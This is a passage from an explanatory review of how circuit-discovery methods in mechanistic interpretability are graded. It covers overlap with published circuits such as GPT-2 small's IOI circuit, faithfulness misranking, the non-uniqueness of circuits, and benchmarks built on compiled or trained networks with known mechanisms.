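| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 |

The patching test replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and the ablation test sets them to zero. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. Its circuit has the best ablation score but contains none of the canonical heads.

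The overlap column covers only CD-T's top 15 nodes, whereas the faithfulness columns cover the whole circuit, which is much larger. In another experiment with the same setting, Seth and colleagues kept 70% of all nodes, which would be about 109 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. The circuit that scored 1.000 may well contain canonical heads ranked below the top 15, so the result doesn't show that CD-T found a second, entirely different circuit for IOI.

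Twelve of CD-T's top 15 nodes are MLPs, but the published circuit contains only attention heads. It omits MLPs because the 2022 study did not work out what they do, although the task depends on them. A tool that ranks MLPs highly may therefore be right but get no credit for it.

The opposite mismatch, in which a circuit contains most of the published nodes but has low faithfulness, is in some ways more worrying. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit. That circuit's faithfulness was 0%, and the figure for the greater-than circuit was 51%. A likely reason is that counting nodes ignores how they are connected. A circuit can include the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers but lack the edges between them, so the signal from the S-Inhibition heads never reaches the name movers.

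Overlap also doesn't give a stable ranking of tools. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that adds noise to every component and learns where the model can tolerate it. In that paper's comparison on IOI, the method recovered the published heads better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a node-level form of attribution patching. In the CircuitKIT table, it finds 5 of 15 heads, fewer than any of the three EAP methods, and ACDC finds only 2. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to their protocol, which forces its variable number of edges into a fixed number of nodes, rather than to ACDC's search.

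### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If overlap is unreliable, one could ignore the published circuit and choose whichever candidate is most faithful. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this in October 2026. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and compared two measurements:

- **Faithfulness:** how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, by KL divergence.
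- **Behaviour:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. Signals outside the circuit come from other prompts, with three different replacements for each test prompt.

They call it misranking when the circuit that scores better on the first measurement does worse on the second. For the greater-than task, they counted valid answers instead of identical ones.

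They began without any search algorithm. They took published circuits, including IOI, and replaced anywhere from one component to three-quarters of them with components from outside the circuit. When they compared pairs of edited IOI circuits, the worse one scored higher on faithfulness with resample ablation in 6.1% of cases. When they compared edited circuits with the published one, the misranking rate was 4.4% with resample ablation, 3.9% with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues had used.

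They then ran four search methods 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, Docstring and an acronym-prediction task. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns which edges to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs, followed in brackets by the average loss in behaviour in percentage points.

| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |
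| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |

The first column is the fairest test because it uses resampling, as the behaviour measurement always does. The other two columns also reflect the disagreement between ablation methods that earlier studies found. Misranking with resample ablation was less common, at 2.5% to 16.2%, on ten artificial networks built to contain a known mechanism.

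The misranking rate of 13% to 24% may partly reflect near-ties. The losses in the first column average only one or two points, and with 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the "worse" circuits might well score higher on another hundred. But larger errors also occurred in the experiment with edited circuits, where 333 of the 2,879 misrankings with resample ablation on the same four tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

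Part of the disagreement also comes from how the two measurements are defined. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of 0.0008 from the model but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives 99% and 1% has the right answer but a divergence of about 1.6. One can reasonably prefer either circuit. Geng and colleagues point out this possibility, but when they pooled the four methods, switching from KL divergence to logit or probability differences lowered the misranking rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4% and 17.6% respectively.

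### Restoring what the circuit normally receives

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals caused the problem. The components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and an ablation changes that input. One circuit may perform better on this unusual input without being closer to the model's normal computation.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the normal signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections, ranging from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted only if faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher on the first set of prompts and again on the second.

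This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, which were typically the outside connections into one component. It worked for 49 of 50 even with resample ablation, where the replacement signals come from real prompts.

The small restorations are the most convincing because they leave nearly all of the ablation in place. Restoring 80% brings both circuits close to the full model, so a change in their order is less informative. The search also had many attempts and looked only at pairs that began in the wrong order, so judging the figure of 96 would require knowing how often the same procedure turns a *correct* ranking into a wrong one. Still, the experiment establishes that the choice between two fixed circuits can depend on a few signals that belong to neither.

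In this study, the published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.0% of test prompts, while circuits from the four search methods averaged between 85.6% and 98.1%. But these prompts all mention the indirect object first, and GPT-2 small is so accurate on IOI that always repeating the first name would match it about as often. The published Docstring circuit agreed with its model only 34.0% of the time, and three of the four methods did slightly better on average. Grading those three by their overlap with the published circuit would penalize them for differing from it, even though their circuits agreed with the model more often on average.

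### Agents that have read the answer key

Some newer tools use a language model to explain what each part of a circuit does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one with Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent receives a list of circuit components and 20 prompts, forms hypotheses about each component, proposes patching experiments and new prompts, and writes a description. A second model, GPT-5, then tries to match each description to one from the paper that published the circuit. The agent looked competitive with human researchers across six published circuits, but so did a simpler version that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

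The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any results. Claude recited the classes of heads, their jobs and their numbers. The answer printed in the paper lists 17 different heads, 16 of which are in the published circuit. A tool that gave this answer would score 94% precision without having looked at GPT-2. Claude wrongly included head 1.4 among the duplicate token heads, and listed 2.2 there as well as under its proper class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

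This contamination was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the heads. It also mostly used its own wording, although the simpler system once described head 9.9 as following a "name mover" pattern. Claude's descriptions were also imperfect, even though it effectively knew the answers.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with a shuffled version of the same results. This would not affect the accuracy of an agent that was only reciting from memory. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still see the pattern through the noise. On other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from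 the prompts alone, which inflates a grade much as memory does.

Grading a tool against published labels only works if the labels are right. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head in their account of IOI, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more regularly on IOI prompts, so the label could still be right there. But an agent that described the head accurately across many texts could lose marks for it. Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem with a large group of heads in a circuit for tracking which object is in which box.

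They also tried a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are higher when heads are more interchangeable within a class than between classes. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings scored −0.28. This independently supports the 2022 classes, but it shows only that the heads in a class are alike, not that the descriptions of them are correct.

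### Do tool builders use the revised accounts?

Later work seems to have only partly taken up the criticisms and corrections of published circuits, though the few recent papers discussed here are not a survey. Criticisms of how to score a circuit have spread further than corrections to what it contains.

Seth and colleagues cite the finding that faithfulness depends on the ablation method as the reason their library reports six kinds of test instead of one. Yet they introduce their IOI experiment as a check on "a behavior whose mechanism is already known", and ask whether the tools recover the "correct" circuit. Zheng and colleagues, also writing in 2026, similarly describe GPT-2 as well understood. Bian and colleagues grade their method against the "canonical" IOI circuit and cite the 2022 account but not the later revisions. They also treat a larger logit difference as better, so a tool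 that leaves out the negative heads scores higher on that measure but lower on their overlap score.

In modular addition, Nguyen cites the Pizza algorithm and the work that unified it with the Clock, and he acknowledges that other algorithms are possible. But when he derives how his network multiplies, he has the attention and MLP layers combine products of sines and cosines exactly as in the original 2023 account, a step that later work revised.

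The papers about evaluation are more careful. Geng and colleagues cite the work on ablation choices, worst-case prompts and statistical tests, and measure the published circuits alongside the new ones instead of assuming the published ones are best. Haklay and colleagues treat disagreement with a published label as a possible fault in the label. Even so, both papers start from the original circuits. Geng and colleagues' IOI reference omits the 63 nodes that Zhang and colleagues had added a month earlier.

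Papers that grade tools against the IOI circuit also use different answer keys. Conmy and colleagues' key has 1,041 edges, and Geng and colleagues' has 963. Seth and colleagues use 15 heads. Haklay and colleagues use 18 heads in six classes, which is the published circuit of 26 heads in seven classes minus the eight backup name movers. Later work has disputed the explanation of that class more than any other.

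## Is there one right circuit, and do built-in answers solve the problem?

There is usually more than one right circuit by the tests researchers normally use. Many subgraphs of a network can reproduce its behaviour, so a tool can disagree with an answer key without being wrong. Networks with a built-in mechanism remove this doubt, but they differ from ordinary networks in ways that affect the tools' scores.

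### 85 circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to let them check every possible circuit. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found that 85 of them always gave the right answer.

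Next, they looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits as a series of logic gates. A neuron's activation can take many values, so an interpretation has to specify which values count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs might have an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if every value above 0.5 counts as 1, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. An interpretation was valid if the gates fitted together through the whole circuit. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

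Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to patching as the algorithm predicts. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

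These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can pass the test fairly easily.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search learns which edges to keep and sets all others to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

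| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. If circuit A were the answer key, a tool that returned circuit B would have 7% precision and 8% recall, even though both circuits produce the right name every time. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 edges in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

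Their results show that grading circuits by overlap can be badly misleading, but they are weaker evidence that the model has many independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to about chance. Circuit B must therefore either depend on some of the shared edges or fail when the rest of the model runs alongside it. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them alone scored 86.7%.

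Those three edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit for "Mary". It probably gives the right answer here because the path supplies what the head copies but not where it attends, so the head attends equally to every position. Since "John" appears twice, the head lowers John's logit more than Mary's. If so, this tiny circuit gets the right name by a method that GPT-2 small does not normally use, and accuracy with everything else set to zero is too weak a test.

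Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges are unnecessary. When they treated prompts with the indirect object first and prompts with the subject first as separate tasks, they found good circuits that lacked the three edges. But on either set alone, a circuit can get a perfect score by always choosing the name in the same position. On the mixed prompts, searches without the three edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

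### Why redundancy lets several subgraphs pass

Chen and colleagues proved in their work on completeness that when edges are joined by OR, the smallest faithful circuit includes only one of them. A mechanism with ten ORs of two edges each would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small faithful circuits. Self-repair can create this kind of redundancy, since a later component may make up for one the search removed.

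Different subgraphs can also pass when every component contributes all the time. Suppose four components add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the lead of "Mary". The first and last add up to 4, and so do the middle two, although the pairs share no component. GPT-2 small has so many edges that near-matches like this are hard to avoid. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a version of this argument, assuming that the edges' effects roughly add up. Different circuits can pass an accuracy test even more easily, because each only has to keep "Mary" ahead.

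Yavuz (2026) measured how many groups of neurons can change a model's answer in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. To answer "Scar" to one question, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made the models answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on each of 32 such cases in three small language models. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it.

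Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer started with a small lead, compared with 4 of the 13 where it started with a large lead. We would expect this difference if the neurons' effects simply add up, because it takes fewer neurons to overcome a small lead. The separate subsets therefore need not mean that the model has two separate mechanisms.

### A core that most circuits share

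*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that circuits for the same task can differ a lot without much effect on accuracy. For each of five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on each of four bands of word frequency and three times on a mixture of the bands, which produced 75 copying circuits in total. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5% of their combined edges on average. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another run's data as on their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

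In the four models above 70 million parameters, a shared core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges found in all five recovered much less, from 67% in the 160-million-parameter model to 14% in the largest one. The circuits therefore share a common mechanism, but a single run may miss part of it.

The circuits agree more on components than on the edges between them. In the largest model, keeping only the edges found in all five conditions (the strict core) gave about 12% accuracy. Keeping every other outgoing edge from the same components as well raised accuracy to about 97%. The strict core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of an induction head. A list of heads may therefore be a more stable answer key than a list of edges, though it is less specific.

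Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks that either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six networks, direct ablations had already confirmed that the two methods used different components. Circuits for the two methods shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same method. Adding the edges specific to one method did not improve performance on the other.

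Different circuits are not always interchangeable in language models either. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for 136 pairs of prompt variants across four tasks and three models. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Some of the failures may come from poor searches, as on IOI, but researchers cannot assume two circuits are equivalent just because each works on its own prompts.

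### Stricter tests or a set of equivalent circuits

One response to non-uniqueness is to make the tests stricter so that fewer circuits pass. Choosing the smallest circuit is unlikely to be enough. Méloux and colleagues question whether to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest accounting for all of the network's internal states, giving a causal reason for each omission, and combining several kinds of test.

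Some evidence suggests that stricter tests make repeated searches agree more. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeatedly ran another search method, Edge Pruning, on IOI. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, they averaged 320 edges, of which 35 appeared in every run. When the circuits had to match all of the model's output probabilities, they averaged 499 edges, of which 226 appeared in every run.

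When paths are redundant, one can require the circuit to contain every branch. Chen and colleagues do this in their completeness study by patching in both directions, because each direction misses edges that the other finds. Keeping the edges from both searches gives a larger circuit with fewer arbitrary choices. But the method misclassifies some edges unless the two searches return about the same number. Compact proofs are stricter, but researchers have used them only on very small networks.

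The other response is to accept a set of equivalent circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions. In practice, researchers can repeat a search and keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the Pythia study.

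If someone claims only that a circuit can do the task, a tool should not score lower for finding a different circuit that passes the same tests. A claim about how the model normally works is stronger and needs stricter tests.

### Compiling a program into weights

Researchers can build a mechanism into a model instead of inferring it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights, without training. RASP's operations correspond roughly to transformer components. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that combine information from several positions become attention heads.

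The program for the proportion of "x", which Miller and colleagues used in their ablation example, first marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (computed by an MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far (computed by an attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

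1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and the order in which they depend on one another.
2. List the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention head from a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that every input is ready when a part needs it.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
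6. Combine everything into ordinary weight matrices.

The resulting network's algorithm is known, and so is the location of every variable. But the choice of ablation can still affect which edges count as part of the circuit, as it did for the position information in this example.

Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they lack layer norm. Trained networks are also thought to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), whereas Tracr keeps every variable separate. Lindner and colleagues could force some overlap by training a compressed version of the residual stream, but components that do nothing in the original network still do nothing after compression.

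### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, aimed for more realistic networks with known circuits. They started with a reference program, assigned its variables to components of a new transformer, and trained that transformer to meet three requirements:

- It must give the right answers.
- If an assigned component gets its activation from another input, the output must change exactly as it would if someone made the same change in the program.
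- If an unassigned component gets its activation from another input, the answer must stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned component supplies the 3x. Two unassigned components contribute x and −x, which cancel. If x is 1 but the assigned component takes its value from an input where x is 4, the output is 14, as the program predicts. But if the component that contributes x takes its value from that other input instead, the output is 8 when it should still be 5, an error that the third requirement penalises.

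Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with duplicate token, S-Inhibition and name mover heads. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until each met both patching requirements on every validation example. The guarantee applies only to this kind of patching and to the task's own inputs. An unassigned component can still contribute a constant that the network's output depends on, and some of these components did matter under zero ablation. The IOI network also gives no evidence about whether GPT-2 small uses the same circuit.

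These networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks do. In one example, the weights were distributed similarly to those of a normally trained network. ACDC's behavior on these networks was also closer to its behavior on ordinary ones. But each network is very small and does only one task, and the gradients were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients are why EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did about as well as ACDC. Some of the differences between tools may therefore come from how the networks were trained.

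### Scoring methods without a reference circuit

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, mainly grades circuit discovery methods by how well their circuits reproduce the behaviour of trained models. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *MIB* fixes the alternative versions of each prompt that supply the replacement activations, because changing the replacements would change the task. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

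A method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. For each size, the benchmark measures faithfulness, the share of the logit difference lost under full ablation that the circuit recovers. If the logit difference is 4 for the intact model, −2 for the fully ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The benchmark then plots faithfulness against circuit size. The area under this curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's in either direction, so lower is better. Leaving out the negative name movers could improve the first measure but worsen the second, which makes the second more suitable when the goal is to explain what the model does.

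Chen, Jin and colleagues object that rewarding small circuits assumes there is one essential core. But two completely different circuits can get the same score on *MIB*, so the benchmark does not require a unique answer.

A bigger limitation is that small circuits hardly affect the scores. The size axis runs evenly from 0 to 1, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges occupy only 5% of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a distance of about 0.035, close to the best methods' results on IOI. The published IOI circuit has about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. The scores also depend on the type of ablation. Methods that used the benchmark's type during their search did better, as its designers expected.

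*MIB* still relies partly on human accounts. Its second part tests whether methods can find particular variables inside a model, and people wrote the algorithms that define those variables. For IOI, its baseline tests use the four S-Inhibition heads from the 2022 paper.

### A known answer or a natural network

*MIB* also includes one artificial network with a built-in IOI circuit, so readers can compare the two kinds of grading. The table gives the distance from the model's behaviour for GPT-2 small, and the same kind of overlap grade that Conmy and colleagues used for the artificial network.

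| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Artificial network (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching edges one at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Patching edges one at a time scores best on GPT-2 small but worst on the artificial network, where it does worse than random circuits. Information flow routes, a method that compares the vectors that components read and write instead of patching them, does poorly on GPT-2 small but nearly as well as EAP on the artificial network. According to *MIB*, edge patching may have scored lower because it takes so long to run that the researchers had to use fewer examples. The reversal could also come from differences between the networks or between the two measures.

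The correct answer is known for certain in the artificial network, but a tool's performance there may not show how it performs on the models that people want to understand. Training the network to ignore unassigned components also removes much of the redundancy that makes natural circuits hard to pin down. This may be one reason Geng and colleagues found that choosing circuits by faithfulness led to the worse circuit less often on artificial networks. GPT-2 small tests a tool on a naturally trained mechanism, but a good score shows only that the tool's circuits reproduce the behaviour under one kind of replacement.

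Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as a worst-case test, and argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This claim is too strong if a method can fail because of unusually small gradients that ordinary networks do not have. A failure is stronger evidence against a method when the method also fails on compiled networks or on networks trained in a different way.
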